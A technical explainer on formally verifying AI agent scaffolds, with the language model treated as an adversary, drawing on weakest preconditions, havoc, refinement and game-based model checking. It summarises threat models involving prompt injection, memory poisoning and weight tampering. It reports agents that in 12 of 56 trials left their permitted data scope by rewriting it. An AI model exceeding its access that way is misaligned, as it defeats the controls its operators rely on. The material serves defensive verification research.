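# Verifying agent software with the language model treated as an arbitrary adversary

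## What it means to assume nothing about a model's answer

An AI agent is a program that leaves some of its decisions to a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. An ordinary program around the model, called the scaffold (or harness, framework or containment layer), sends it text, reads its answers and turns some of them into actions, such as a bank transfer or the deletion of a file. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a requirement in every possible run. No known method does this for a large language model as a whole, but the scaffold is conventional software, which formal verification has handled for decades.

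Verifying the scaffold separately from the model means assuming nothing about the model's answers. Each time the scaffold calls the model, the proof must cover every answer the model could return. A requirement that holds for every possible answer holds whether the model is excellent, broken, or controlled by an attacker. Some requirements worth having do not hold for every answer, and much of the theory is about identifying them in advance.

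### The loop

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst for policing agents' actions, describes the scaffold's work as a loop. At each step the scaffold builds an input from the user's task and a record of everything so far, then calls the model, which answers with either the next tool call or a statement that the task is complete. (A tool is a function the agent may use, such as one that reads an inbox or sends money.) The scaffold parses the answer into something a program can handle, checks whether its rules permit the action, carries the action out, adds the result to the record and starts again.

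Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. Their agent's memory initially holds the user's input. A decision model reads the memory, and a small function checks the model's output to determine whether to stop. If the agent continues, an execution model produces a result, another small function writes that result into the memory, and the loop returns to the decision model. Everything except the two models is simple code that runs in time proportional to the length of its input.

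The parsing step is easy to overlook, but a proof about the scaffold has to cover answers in a form the scaffold doesn't expect. Such answers are ordinary even without an attacker. Qiao and colleagues ran such an agent on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with no attacker present, and with one of their models, GLM4.5-air, it failed on 90 of them because an answer hit the length limit or came in an invalid format.

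### Why the model resists proof

Proving a model correct requires an exact definition of "correct", regardless of the model's size. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that should label dogs as dogs. A proof would need a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and Bollig writes that "if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore". Narrower properties can be stated exactly, such as that a small change to a picture leaves its label unchanged. Nobody has an exact definition of what it means for a general-purpose language model to answer well.

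Even with an exact requirement, the computation is hard. For a feed-forward network with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, one can ask whether some input in a given region produces an output in another given region. Bollig presents the standard proof that this question is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. The proof turns a logical formula with $k$ clauses into a network whose output is the number of clauses that a given assignment of true and false satisfies. The output can reach $k$ exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is already known to be NP-hard.

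Verifying language models is hard in practice as well as in the worst case. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that formal verifiers time out or become too imprecise to be useful beyond roughly ten million parameters, and language models are far larger than that. Treating the model as a black box and trying its inputs one by one is also impractical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that such a verifier may have to query all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word fragments), there are about $10^{47}$ inputs of length ten. The most ambitious direct result is probably *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which verifies one behaviour, closing a quotation mark, at the scale of the 2019 model GPT-2. The researchers verified a circuit they had constructed,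 not the mechanism the original model had learned, and they kept a counterexample from outside the declared set of inputs.

The last obstacle arises when the model has unlimited memory. Qiao and colleagues prove that a single transformer (the usual architecture of language models) with fixed numerical precision cannot imitate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. But their looping agent can, because each pass through the loop carries out one step of the machine and the memory serves as its tape. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it ever halts. For any machine, one could build an agent that imitates it and makes a payment if the machine halts. An algorithm that could decide whether each such agent ever pays could also decide whether each machine halts, so no such algorithm exists.

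This last argument rules out a general method, but not a proof about a particular agent, and real memory is finite anyway. For deployed systems, the missing specification and the sheer size seem to be the more serious obstacles.

All of these difficulties concern how the model arrives at its answer. A proof that covers every possible answer doesn't depend on how the model produced it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) uses this idea to verify a small agent framework called PocketFlow. It represents the model as a procedure with a declared answer type and no code inside. Verification languages have a built-in construct, called havoc, for such an arbitrary value. The set of answers to cover then depends only on the declared type, so it stays the same if someone retrains or replaces the model.

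### A payment agent

The running example is an agent that has a budget of 100 and may call its model at most 5 times. The agent's task is to pay an invoice of 60.

```
spent, calls, paid, history = 0, 0, false, []
while calls < 5:
    text   = call_model(build_input(invoice = 60, history))
    answer = parse(text)              # Pay(amount), Finish or Other
    calls  = calls + 1
    if answer is Finish: stop
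    if answer is Pay(amount) and spent + amount <= 100:
        execute_payment(amount)
        spent = spent + amount
        paid  = paid or (amount == 60)
    history = history + [answer, spent]
```

The parser accepts Pay with a positive whole-number amount, or Finish, and classes everything else as Other. The scaffold ignores an Other answer, though it still uses up a call. The invoice counts as settled once the scaffold executes a single payment of exactly 60.

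That last rule is needed to keep spending within the budget. If the parser allowed negative amounts, the model could answer Pay(−100), which would pass the check and lower `spent` to −100. It could then answer Pay(200), which would also pass, since −100 + 200 is 100. The scaffold would have sent out 200 from a budget of 100. A sensible model would never give these answers and a tester might not think to try them, but a proof has to cover every possible answer, including these.

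The example will serve two questions. Can the agent ever exceed the budget? And will it pay the invoice?

They belong to different classes of requirement. A *safety property* says that something bad never happens. "The agent never spends more than 100" is one: if it fails, it fails at a definite payment, and the record up to that payment is all the evidence anyone needs. A *liveness property* says that something good eventually happens, so that no finite stretch of a run can refute it. Remove the limit of 5 calls, and "the agent eventually pays the invoice" is a liveness property, because however long the model has dithered, the right answer may still come next. (With the limit in place, a run that has used its five calls without paying has failed for good. Strictly speaking the second question is then about a goal with a deadline, but it is still a question about progress, and the distinction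 will matter again when the limit comes off.)

Two more terms come from game theory. The *environment* is everything whose moves the program being verified does not control. For the payment agent, this is the language model, assuming the payment service carries out the scaffold's instructions. A *strategy* is a rule that determines a player's next move from what that player has seen so far. "Answer Pay(60), then Finish" is a strategy for the model, and so is "answer Pay(50) first, and halve the amount after every refusal". Once the scaffold has spent 50 under the second strategy, the remaining budget is permanently too small for a payment of 60.

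Moon and Varshney define the model in just this way, as any function from the history so far to an action. Real models choose their words partly at random, and the definition copes with that too, because once the random draws have fallen, the run is one that some fixed strategy would also have produced. Write $S$ for the scaffold, $\sigma$ for a strategy of the model and $\varphi$ for the requirement. The claim to prove is then

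$$\text{for every } \sigma:\quad \mathrm{run}(S,\sigma) \text{ satisfies } \varphi.$$

This claim is in a sense much larger than one about a particular model, but it is also much easier to check. The input that the scaffold builds can influence payments only through the model's answer, and the proof already allows for every answer, so it can ignore `build_input` and `history`. That leaves three values: `spent` between 0 and 100, `calls` between 0 and 5, and `paid`, which is true or false. They have at most 1,212 combinations, whereas there are about 11 billion sequences of five answers, even if all amounts above 100 are grouped with Other.

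The missing specification has also become less of a problem, since "`spent` is at most 100" is a complete and exact requirement. Not every requirement can be stated so exactly. Moon and Varshney limit their method to requirements about actions and the system's state, which leaves out truthfulness, for example. When a requirement is first written in English, a person or a program has to translate it, and if the translation is wrong, a proof doesn't show that the software meets the original requirement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports one benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

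### Giving the adversary the whole model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. In 2026, several groups working on agent security wrote threat models that assume the attacker fully controls the language model.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, study a service that stores the data of many hotels in one database. An agent works for a user who is allowed to see only some hotels' data, and nobody should be able to trick it into reading the rest. They assume an attacker who can put any text in front of the model and who fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments. Their goal, which has the same form as the claim above, is that every sequence of tool calls in a user's session returns only rows belonging to hotels the user may see. They call the assumption "deliberately maximal", and decline to model an agent that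 resists manipulation with some probability.

Tiffany and colleagues go a little further with Sapien. Their attacker may plant instructions in material that the agent reads (a prompt injection), poison its memory or modify the model's weights, and can thereby force it to propose any tool call. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) has no outside attacker and treats the model itself as the adversary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) lets the model compute the arguments of its calls from the agent's whole memory, including secrets, which matters when the requirement covers leaks as well as payments.

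A malicious email, a misreading or a model with aims of its own could each lead to the answer Pay(500). The scaffold has to refuse it in every case, so a safety proof about the scaffold doesn't depend on which of them is to blame.

Assuming nothing about the model's answer yields a guarantee that does not depend on how good the model is. Baig and colleagues conclude that measuring how often injections succeed would add nothing to their security argument, since a defence that holds even when the model is totally compromised gets no stronger from evidence that compromise is difficult. They write that a long series of harmless trials "bounds a rate and not a possibility". It also bounds the rate only for conditions like those of the trials, and an attacker has no reason to keep to those conditions.

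Each of these threat models still assumes some limits on the attacker, and the guarantee can fail if those limits don't hold. Baig and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot forge signatures, obtain database passwords or run code on the server. Their design takes the user's scope from a signed credential and removes the hotel's identifier from the tools, so that no tool call can name a hotel outside that scope. In 12 of 56 trials, the agents still got outside the scope by rewriting it, because the set-up had left it where they could write to it. I would not count this against the reasoning, which assumes that the agent cannot change the scope, but it shows how much the guarantee depends on that assumption. Baig and colleagues also state that their argument is conditional and is not a machine-checked proof.

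Sapien also relies on a second language model, which turns the user's request into a policy, a set of rules for permissible sequences of tool calls, before the agent starts. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy blocks payments to another vendor, payments of an invented amount, and any payment before the agent has read the list of invoices. Tiffany and colleagues assume nothing about the answers of the agent's model, but they assume that the policy-writing model does its job as long as it sees only the request and the tools' documentation.

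They then check whether each policy permits *any* sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. On 949 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, the policies ruled out between 93.2 and 95.2% of the attacks, depending on the model. These percentages count attacks for which the check found no successful sequence, and don't measure how often a model follows an injected instruction. The results are weaker than a theorem because some of the verdicts rest on a search by another language model and on human judgement.

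Tiffany and colleagues also state that Sapien provides safety but not liveness. An injection that makes the agent stop working produces no forbidden call, so the policy has nothing to block. The payment agent fails this way when the model answers Finish on its first call, because the scaffold has spent nothing and the invoice is still open.

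## Demonic choice, havoc and weakest preconditions

Proving something about every possible answer requires a way to calculate with a statement whose result nobody knows in advance. Computer science has had one since the 1970s. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, presented a small programming language in which a programmer can leave choices open. One of his examples sets `m` to the larger of two numbers:

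```
if  x >= y  ->  m := x
[]  y >= x  ->  m := y
fi
```

The condition to the left of an arrow is called the guard, and the command to the right may run only if the guard is true. If `x` equals `y`, both guards are true and either command may run, so the program must be correct whichever one runs. Dijkstra admits that he "had to overcome a considerable mental resistance" to such programs. On the hardware he knew, if a program behaved differently the second time it ran, the machine was usually faulty.

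### Working backwards from the requirement

For a statement $S$ and a condition $Q$, the *weakest precondition* $wp(S,Q)$ is the least demanding condition on the starting state under which $S$ must terminate with $Q$ true. If $S$ adds 60 to `spent` and $Q$ is "`spent` is at most 100", the weakest precondition is that `spent` is at most 40. To find it, replace `spent` in $Q$ by `spent + 60` and simplify. The basic rules are

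$$
\begin{aligned}
wp(x := E,\ Q) &= Q \text{ with } E \text{ in place of } x\\
wp(S;T,\ Q) &= wp(S,\ wp(T,Q))\\
wp(\text{if } B \text{ then } S \text{ else } T,\ Q) &= (B \Rightarrow wp(S,Q)) \wedge (\neg B \Rightarrow wp(T,Q)).
\end{aligned}
$$

Because of the rule for sequences, the calculation runs backwards from the end of the program. For a guarded choice like the one above, at least one guard must be true, and *every* command whose guard is true must lead to $Q$, so it makes no difference who or what chooses.

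Loops are harder because the number of passes may depend on the starting state. Dijkstra defines $H_k(Q)$ as the condition under which the loop must end with $Q$ true after at most $k$ passes. The loop's weakest precondition is that $H_k(Q)$ holds for some $k$. In practice, people rarely calculate these conditions. They look for an *invariant*, a condition that every pass preserves, and a *variant*, a whole number that every pass lowers by at least 1 and that never drops below zero while the loop is running. By Dijkstra's theorem, a loop that has both and starts with the invariant true will end with the invariant still true and the loop's guard false. Finding the two is the part he thinks calls for "invention".

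### Havoc, assert and assume

Later verification languages have a separate statement for the open choice. Leino (2016), in *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, gives the rules for Boogie, a language into which automatic verifiers translate a program before passing it to a theorem prover:

$$
\begin{aligned}
wp(\text{havoc } x,\ Q) &= \forall x.\ Q\\
wp(\text{assert } E,\ Q) &= E \wedge Q\\
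wp(\text{assume } E,\ Q) &= E \Rightarrow Q.
\end{aligned}
$$

`havoc x` gives `x` an arbitrary value, so $Q$ must hold for every value of `x`. The program goes wrong if it reaches `assert E` when $E$ is false. At `assume E`, the verifier disregards any run in which $E$ is false. `havoc x; assume 0 <= x` therefore gives `x` an arbitrary non-negative value, and its weakest precondition is that $Q$ holds for every $x$ with $0 \le x$.

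With `assume false`, the rule gives $\text{false} \Rightarrow Q$, which is true for every $Q$. Any requirement after that statement is provable, even a contradictory one, because no run remains that could violate it. Dijkstra's language has no such statement. One of his basic laws, the "Law of the Excluded Miracle", says that $wp(S,\text{false})$ is always false, which means that no program can end in a state that satisfies an impossible condition. An `assume` statement is an instruction to the verifier, and a computer could not execute `assume false`.

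It still has a legitimate use, in Leino's treatment of loops. For a loop with guard $E$, body $S$ and invariant $J$, the verifier checks this program instead:

```
assert J
havoc (every variable that S changes); assume J
if E:
    S
    assert J
    assume false
```

The first line checks that the invariant holds at the start. The havoc and assume then move to the start of an arbitrary iteration, where the verifier can rely only on $J$. If the guard is true, the body runs once and must restore $J$, after which `assume false` discards that path. The rest of the program continues from the case in which the guard is false. Leino's weakest preconditions do not cover termination, so proving that a loop terminates requires a separate argument using its variant.

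### From havoc to an actual model

A proof about havoc concerns a program that nobody deploys, since the real scaffold calls a real model. The link between the two is *refinement*, a theory that Ralph-Johan Back began in his 1978 doctoral thesis and that Carroll Morgan and Joseph Morris developed further. A program $T$ refines a program $S$, written $S \sqsubseteq T$, if

$$wp(S,Q) \Rightarrow wp(T,Q) \quad\text{for every } Q.$$

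If $T$ refines $S$, then $T$ guarantees everything that $S$ guarantees. *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) gives the example of a specification that lets somebody else set `x` to any value from 0 to 9. The assignment `x := 3` refines it, and so does a choice between 3 and 7, because both only remove values that a user of the specification already had to be ready for.

Let $m$ be any model whose answers belong to the declared type, and let $h$ be the history it reads. The weakest precondition of `havoc answer` is that $Q$ holds for every answer of that type, while the weakest precondition of `answer := m(h)` is that $Q$ holds for $m(h)$. The first implies the second, so the model refines the havoc statement. A model that draws its answer at random also refines it, because $Q$ then has to hold only for the answers the model might draw.

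This settles one statement in the middle of a loop, and a further property extends it to the whole program. Weakest preconditions are *monotonic*: if $P$ implies $Q$, then $wp(S,P)$ implies $wp(S,Q)$. Suppose the scaffold runs some code $A$, calls the model, and then runs $B$. The weakest precondition of the whole is

$$wp(A,\ wp(\text{call},\ wp(B,Q))).$$

Replacing havoc with the real model weakens the middle condition or leaves it unchanged, and by monotonicity the same holds for the whole expression. Similar arguments cover conditionals and loops. A property proved with havoc therefore holds for every model whose answers lie in the havocked type.

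The result applies to guarantees about single runs. It can fail for hyperproperties such as secrecy, which compare several runs. It also assumes that havoc describes the call correctly, in particular that the call returns and changes only the answer.

If the havocked value is a text string, the theorem applies to practically any language model, and the parser is part of the program being verified. If it is an already parsed value such as Pay(amount), the theorem applies only when the parser delivers values of that type.

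### An angel and a demon

Back and von Wright treat programs as contracts between agents that make choices. They call the agent whose goals matter to the analyst the angel, and the other agent the demon. The demon need not be hostile and may just have other priorities. But the angel cannot influence it, so the angel can be certain of reaching a goal only by preparing for the worst choices the demon could make.

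Writing $\sqcap$ for a choice by the demon and $\sqcup$ for a choice by the angel, the rules are

$$
\begin{aligned}
wp(S \sqcap T,\ Q) &= wp(S,Q) \wedge wp(T,Q)\\
wp(S \sqcup T,\ Q) &= wp(S,Q) \vee wp(T,Q).
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose `x` is 0 and the options are to add 1 or to add 2. If the angel chooses, it can make `x` equal to either 1 or 2, whichever is needed. If the demon chooses, the only guarantee is that `x` will be 1 or 2. Havoc extends the demon's choice to all values of a type, so the postcondition must hold for every value. For its angelic counterpart, the postcondition only has to hold for some value.

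If the angel reaches an assert whose condition is false, it has broken the contract and loses. If it reaches an assume whose condition is false, it is released from the contract and wins. Back and von Wright call `assume false` the best of all contracts, because the angel wins it from any starting state and for any goal. A contract guarantees $Q$ exactly when the angel has a winning strategy, meaning a way of choosing that leads to $Q$ or to release, whatever the demon does.

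Back and von Wright use hidden information to explain why a computer can be said to make free choices. A machine whose behaviour is completely fixed still looks arbitrary to an agent that cannot see its internal state. For example, a language model's weights determine every answer when its randomness is switched off, but the proof about the scaffold doesn't use the weights.

Whether the payment agent can finish with the invoice paid depends on whether the angel or the demon picks the model's answers. If the angel picks them, the agent can do so if it has already paid, or if it has a call left and `spent` is at most 40. The second condition holds at the start. If the demon picks them, the agent is sure to finish with the invoice paid only if it has already paid, because the demon can answer Finish at once. The agent has not paid at the start, so payment is not guaranteed. The angelic calculation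 shows that the scaffold allows the agent to pay, though a particular model may not choose answers that lead to payment.

Programmers do use angelic choice in software that runs. *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* notes that Floyd used it to write backtracking algorithms concisely, such as one for placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A backtracking program tries an option and undoes it if it leads nowhere. The program can undo a queen's placement because the board is in memory, but a scaffold usually cannot undo a payment.

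### The payment agent, line by line

For the budget proof, the payment agent reduces to a few lines. This shorter version replaces the early stop with a flag, `done`, and omits the history and `paid` because neither affects the budget.

```
spent, calls, done := 0, 0, false
while calls < 5 and not done:
    havoc answer
    calls := calls + 1
    if answer is Finish:
        done := true
    else if answer is Pay(amount) and spent + amount <= 100:
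        spent := spent + amount
```

The candidate invariant is `spent <= 100`. It holds at the start because `spent` is 0. The proof that a pass preserves it works backward from the last line. For `spent <= 100` to hold after the assignment, `spent + amount <= 100` must hold before it, and the check on the line above ensures this. For Finish, Other and a payment that fails the check, `spent` doesn't change, so the condition needed beforehand is `spent <= 100` itself.

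The line that raises `calls` doesn't change the condition, because the condition doesn't mention `calls`. At the havoc line, the condition must hold for every answer. Finish is one of the answers, so the weakest precondition of the whole body is again `spent <= 100`. The invariant implies this precondition, which completes this half of the proof.

The loop terminates because the variant `5 - calls` is at least 1 whenever the loop continues and falls by 1 on each pass. This requires the scaffold to increment `calls` on every pass, whatever the model answers. If it counted only executed payments, a demon could keep the loop running forever by always answering Other.

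This proof never uses the fact that amounts are positive, so it also works for a parser that accepts negative ones. If the demon then answers Pay(−50) followed by Pay(150), `spent` ends at 100, as the invariant allows, but 150 has left the account. The theorem still holds for `spent`, but `spent` no longer measures how much money the agent has sent.

A correct statement needs a variable that does. Verification languages allow *ghost variables*, which exist only for the proof and which a compiler can leave out. Let `sent` start at 0 and add up the positive amounts that the scaffold pays:

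```
sent  := sent + max(amount, 0)
spent := spent + amount
```

The intended property is `sent <= 100`. Taken alone it fails as an invariant: with `sent` at 0 and `spent` at −50, the check admits a payment of 150. A stronger candidate is `sent = spent and spent <= 100`. Working backwards through the two assignments gives

$$sent + \max(amount, 0) = spent + amount \quad\wedge\quad spent + amount \le 100.$$

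The budget check supplies the second part. In the first part, `sent` and `spent` are equal before the payment and cancel, which leaves $\max(amount,0) = amount$. That is true exactly when the amount is not negative. The calculation has turned up the missing check:

```
else if answer is Pay(amount) and amount >= 0 and spent + amount <= 100:
```

With this line, every pass preserves the stronger invariant whatever the answer, and `sent` never exceeds 100. The original parser has the same effect because it accepts only positive amounts, as long as the proof includes it.

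A weakest precondition concerns the state at the end of a run, but the agent must *never* overspend. Placing `assert sent + amount <= 100` directly before each payment covers the states in between. The invariant and the check together imply the assertion, so the proof hardly changes.

### A procedure with no body

In practice, a verifier does these calculations, and the programmer has to tell it that the model is unknown. Verification languages let a programmer declare a procedure without writing its code. In Boogie, a semicolon after the procedure's signature marks the missing body. The payment agent's model call could read:

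```
procedure CallModel(input: Text) returns (answer: Answer);
```

Boogie verifies a call using only the procedure's specification, even if the procedure has a body. As Leino explains, the verifier replaces the call with steps that assert the precondition, apply havoc to the results and to any global variables the procedure may change, and assume the postcondition. `CallModel` has no postcondition, so only the havoc is left. Its declaration also lists no global variables that the call may change. Boogie would check that list against the procedure's body, but `CallModel` has no body, so the empty list is an assumption about the model call.

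Dafny, a programming language whose verifier translates programs into Boogie, works in much the same way. The *Specifications* chapter of its manual gives the example of a method with no body and the postcondition that its result is greater than 0. If the programmer writes no postcondition, Dafny uses `ensures true`, which gives callers no information. For a single value, the programmer can also write `answer := *`, which assigns an arbitrary value of the right type, according to the manual's *Statements* chapter.

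Adding a postcondition to the model call makes proofs easier, but a real model may violate it. If someone declares that the model's payments always satisfy `1 <= amount` and `amount <= 100 - spent`, the verifier will accept a scaffold with no budget check, even though a real model could still answer Pay(500). Also, once `spent` reaches 100, no amount satisfies both conditions, so the assumption amounts to `assume false` and the verifier ignores everything that a payment answer could cause from then on.

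Boogie's language reference calls a program with contradictory assumptions "vacuously correct" and suggests testing for this by replacing the code with `assert false` and seeing whether the proof still succeeds. Putting `assert false` just after the model call would not expose the contradiction that arises when `spent` is 100, because a suitable amount exists whenever `spent` is below 100 and the assertion would fail in those cases. The safer declaration has no postcondition and leaves the checking to the scaffold's own code.

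### When the answer has no size limit

If a string type has no maximum length, havoc on a string is a choice among infinitely many values. This doesn't matter for an invariant, which must hold for every value however many there are, but reasoning about termination needs more care.

An agent might ask its model for a list of subtasks and then work through the list, one subtask per pass. Every run ends because every list is finite, but no fixed number of passes is enough for all runs, because the model can always write a longer list. Dijkstra's formula for loops requires the loop to end within some number of passes $k$ that is fixed before the loop starts. The formula therefore does not guarantee that this loop terminates, even though it always does.

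The formula relies on a property called *continuity*. Let $Q_k$ be the condition that the list has at most $k$ items. After the model has answered, some $Q_k$ is certain to hold. But before it answers, there is no single $k$ for which $Q_k$ is certain to hold:

$$wp(\text{havoc } n,\ \exists k.\ n \le k) = \text{true}, \qquad \exists k.\ wp(\text{havoc } n,\ n \le k) = \text{false},$$

where $n$ ranges over the natural numbers. For a continuous statement, the two sides would be equal. A choice among finitely many values is continuous, and havoc over an infinite type is not. Back and von Wright allow infinite choices all the same. They concede that a statement which could really make any of the choices would be hard to implement, but find it "perfectly acceptable" as a contract, and they define loops by recursion instead of counting passes.

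The termination proof for the subtask agent also has to change, because before the model answers, a whole-number variant would have to exceed the length of every possible list, which no whole number can do. The variant can instead be a pair of numbers. The first is 1 until the list exists and 0 afterwards, and the second is the number of subtasks left. Pairs are compared by the first number, and by the second only if the first numbers are equal. Each pass then lowers the pair, and no sequence of such pairs can decrease forever.

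Limiting the length of answers makes the choice finite again, but the resulting bound on the number of passes may be too large to be useful. The payment agent avoids this problem because its variant, `5 - calls`, doesn't depend on the answers. If the subtask agent's model may add new items on every pass, a demon can keep the list from running out, so the scaffold needs a limit like the payment agent's.

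## Games against the model: open-system model checking and synthesis

Weakest preconditions handle the model's choices one statement at a time. Treating the whole run as a game between scaffold and model gives the same safety verdicts. It also helps with two questions that havoc alone does not answer: whether any scaffold could meet a given requirement, and whether an option remains available if the model never takes it.

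### A game on a graph

The game graph has a node for every state the agent can be in and an arrow for every possible step. The model owns the nodes where the scaffold is waiting for an answer, and the scaffold owns the rest. A *play* is an infinite path along the arrows from the starting node (a run that has ended loops on its last node). A player's *strategy* chooses the next arrow at each node that player owns, based on the play so far. A player's *winning region* is the set of nodes from which that player has a strategy that wins against every strategy of the opponent. In a *safety game*, the scaffold wins every play that avoids a given set $B$ of bad nodes.

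In a finished deterministic scaffold, each of the scaffold's nodes has a single outgoing arrow, so only the model makes choices. In *Some Models and Tools for Open Systems*, Faella and Legay (2009) call safety in the worst environment pessimistic and note that checking it amounts to ordinary safety checking, which searches for any path to a bad node regardless of who makes the moves. Optimistic safety requires only that the most favourable environment keeps the system safe. A payment agent with no budget check is optimistically safe, because a model that answers Pay(60) and then Finish keeps it within budget. A successful trial with a well-behaved model establishes only optimistic safety.

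The scaffold becomes a real player while some of its decisions are still open. The standard algorithm for this case works backwards from the bad nodes. It starts with $A_0 = B$ and repeats

$$
\begin{aligned}
A_{i+1} = A_i\ &\cup\ \{\text{model nodes with \emph{some} arrow into } A_i\}\\
&\cup\ \{\text{scaffold nodes with \emph{every} arrow into } A_i\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

$A_i$ contains the nodes from which the model can force the game into a bad node within $i$ moves. On a finite graph the set eventually stops growing, and the final set $A$ is the model's winning region. Outside $A$, every scaffold node has at least one arrow that stays outside, and no model node has an arrow into $A$. The scaffold can therefore keep the game outside $A$ forever, so every node belongs to one player's winning region or the other's. An implementation that looks at each arrow only once runs in time proportional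 to the size of the graph.

The payment agent's graph becomes finite if we merge all overspent states into one bad node and all amounts above 100 into one answer. In the first case, the scaffold has no budget check and executes every payment. The first pass adds the scaffold nodes that hold a payment larger than the remaining budget. The second adds every model node with a call left, because some amount always exceeds the remaining budget. The third adds the scaffold nodes that lead back to such a model node, for example after an affordable payment. The fourth adds nothing. The starting node entered the set on the second pass, so the model wins by immediately requesting more than 100.

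With the budget check in place, no arrow leads from a state within budget to the bad node. The first pass therefore adds no nodes, and the scaffold wins from every node except the bad one.

### Options the model never takes

Both verdicts concern what happens along each single run. Requirements of this kind are called linear-time, and the usual language for them is linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". Branching-time logics describe the whole tree of possible runs. In the logic CTL, one can write

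$$\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\ \textit{finished},$$

which means that from every reachable point, some continuation reaches the end. In other words, finishing always remains possible.

If the payment agent has no limit of 5 calls, an ordinary model checker, a program that tests a state graph against a temporal formula, accepts this requirement. Finish is a possible answer at every language model call, so some branch always leads to the end. But if the actual language model never answers Finish, the agent never takes that branch.

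Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced *module checking* in 1996 for systems whose environment may behave like this. *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (Bozzelli and Murano, 2017) defines it using the tree of all the system's runs. At each node it controls, the environment keeps any non-empty set of branches and prunes the rest, and it may choose differently each time the run returns to the same state. At the system's own nodes, every branch stays. The system passes if *every* tree that can result satisfies the formula.

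One of these trees has no Finish branches, so the payment agent fails. The unpruned tree is also among them, so a system that passes module checking always passes ordinary model checking. The selection must be non-empty because the definition covers only environments that cannot block the system. For an agent, this means every model call returns.

Bozzelli (2011) points out in *New results on pushdown module checking with imperfect information* that a system can fail both a requirement and its negation. For example, an agent can fail "finishing always remains possible" because some model never finishes, and also fail "at some point, finishing becomes impossible" because another model always leaves finishing possible.

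The environment cannot remove the scaffold's branches. Suppose the scaffold checks for an operator's stop signal on every pass, and the operator counts as part of the system. Then the requirement "stopping always remains possible" passes module checking whatever the model does. An ordinary model checker accepts this requirement, but it also accepts one whose exit depends on the model, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds of exit.

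The two methods give the same result for every linear-time requirement. Pruning only removes runs, so if every run in the full tree satisfies the requirement, so does every run in a pruned tree. The converse holds because the full tree is one of the trees to check. Staying within budget and paying the invoice within five calls are linear-time requirements, so ordinary model checking is enough to check them.

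The extra generality of module checking requires a lot more computation. *Module Checking of Pushdown Multi-Agent Systems* (Bozzelli, Murano and Peron, 2020) lists the known complexity results for finite-state and pushdown systems. A finite-state system has a fixed number of states. A pushdown system also has a stack of unlimited height, which a scaffold needs if sub-agent calls can be nested to any depth, with each agent waiting for its sub-agent's result before continuing. $\mathrm{CTL}^*$ is a richer logic that contains both CTL and LTL.

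| Problem | CTL | $\mathrm{CTL}^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking, finite-state | polynomial time | polynomial memory (PSPACE) |
| Module checking, finite-state | exponential time | doubly exponential time |
| Model checking, pushdown | exponential time | doubly exponential time |
| Module checking, pushdown | doubly exponential time | triply exponential time |

These bounds are tight, but they describe worst cases in which the formula may grow as well as the system. For a fixed formula, module checking takes time polynomial in the size of a finite-state system. This is encouraging for scaffolds, whose requirements are usually much smaller than their state graphs.

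Module checking attracted little research for years because people thought that ATL already covered it. ATL is a logic that can express that a group of agents has a strategy to achieve something. According to Bozzelli and Murano, Jamroga and Murano showed in 2014 that this belief was wrong. In module checking, a pruned environment stays pruned for the whole formula, but an ATL formula with several nested claims about strategies allows new strategies at each claim. An environment in module checking may also keep several branches open, while a strategy in ATL selects one move. The first difference matters for the Finish example because a model that has ruled out Finish must not get the option back halfway through the evaluation.

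### Constructing a scaffold that wins

Model checking starts from a scaffold that somebody has written, whereas synthesis constructs a system from a specification. Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for circuits in 1957, with a logical specification of how the circuit's outputs must respond to its inputs. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied the version for LTL in 1989, under the name *reactive synthesis*. The algorithm takes a formula and a list of which variables the system controls and which the environment controls. It either constructs a system that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does, or reports that the formula is *unrealizable*, meaning no such system exists.

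A formula can be unrealizable even when the system could satisfy each part alone. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the environment picks a whole number $x$ at each step and the system answers with a whole number $y$. If $x$ is below 2, the *next* $y$ must be above 1. If $x$ is at least 2, the *current* $y$ must be below $x$. If the environment picks 1 and then 2, the second $y$ must be above 1 and below 2, which is impossible for a whole number.

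The environment wins with the sequence "1, then 2" whatever the system does, so Rodríguez and colleagues call the sequence an unconditional explanation. To find one, they write out the formula for $k$ steps and use a solver to check whether environment moves exist such that, for all system moves, the formula fails. If the environment has to react to the system's moves, they alternate the two kinds of quantifier. A designer can see from such an explanation which demand to give up, and it is much easier to read than a complete strategy for the environment.

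Suppose the payment agent must stay within budget and settle the invoice within five calls. If the scaffold may pay only what the model proposes, the requirement is unrealizable, and "answer Other every time" is an unconditional explanation. If the scaffold may also make payments on its own initiative, synthesis produces a scaffold that pays 60 at once and ignores the model. More generally, a scaffold that completes a task with every possible model also completes it with one that always returns the same useless answer, so the task doesn't need a language model.

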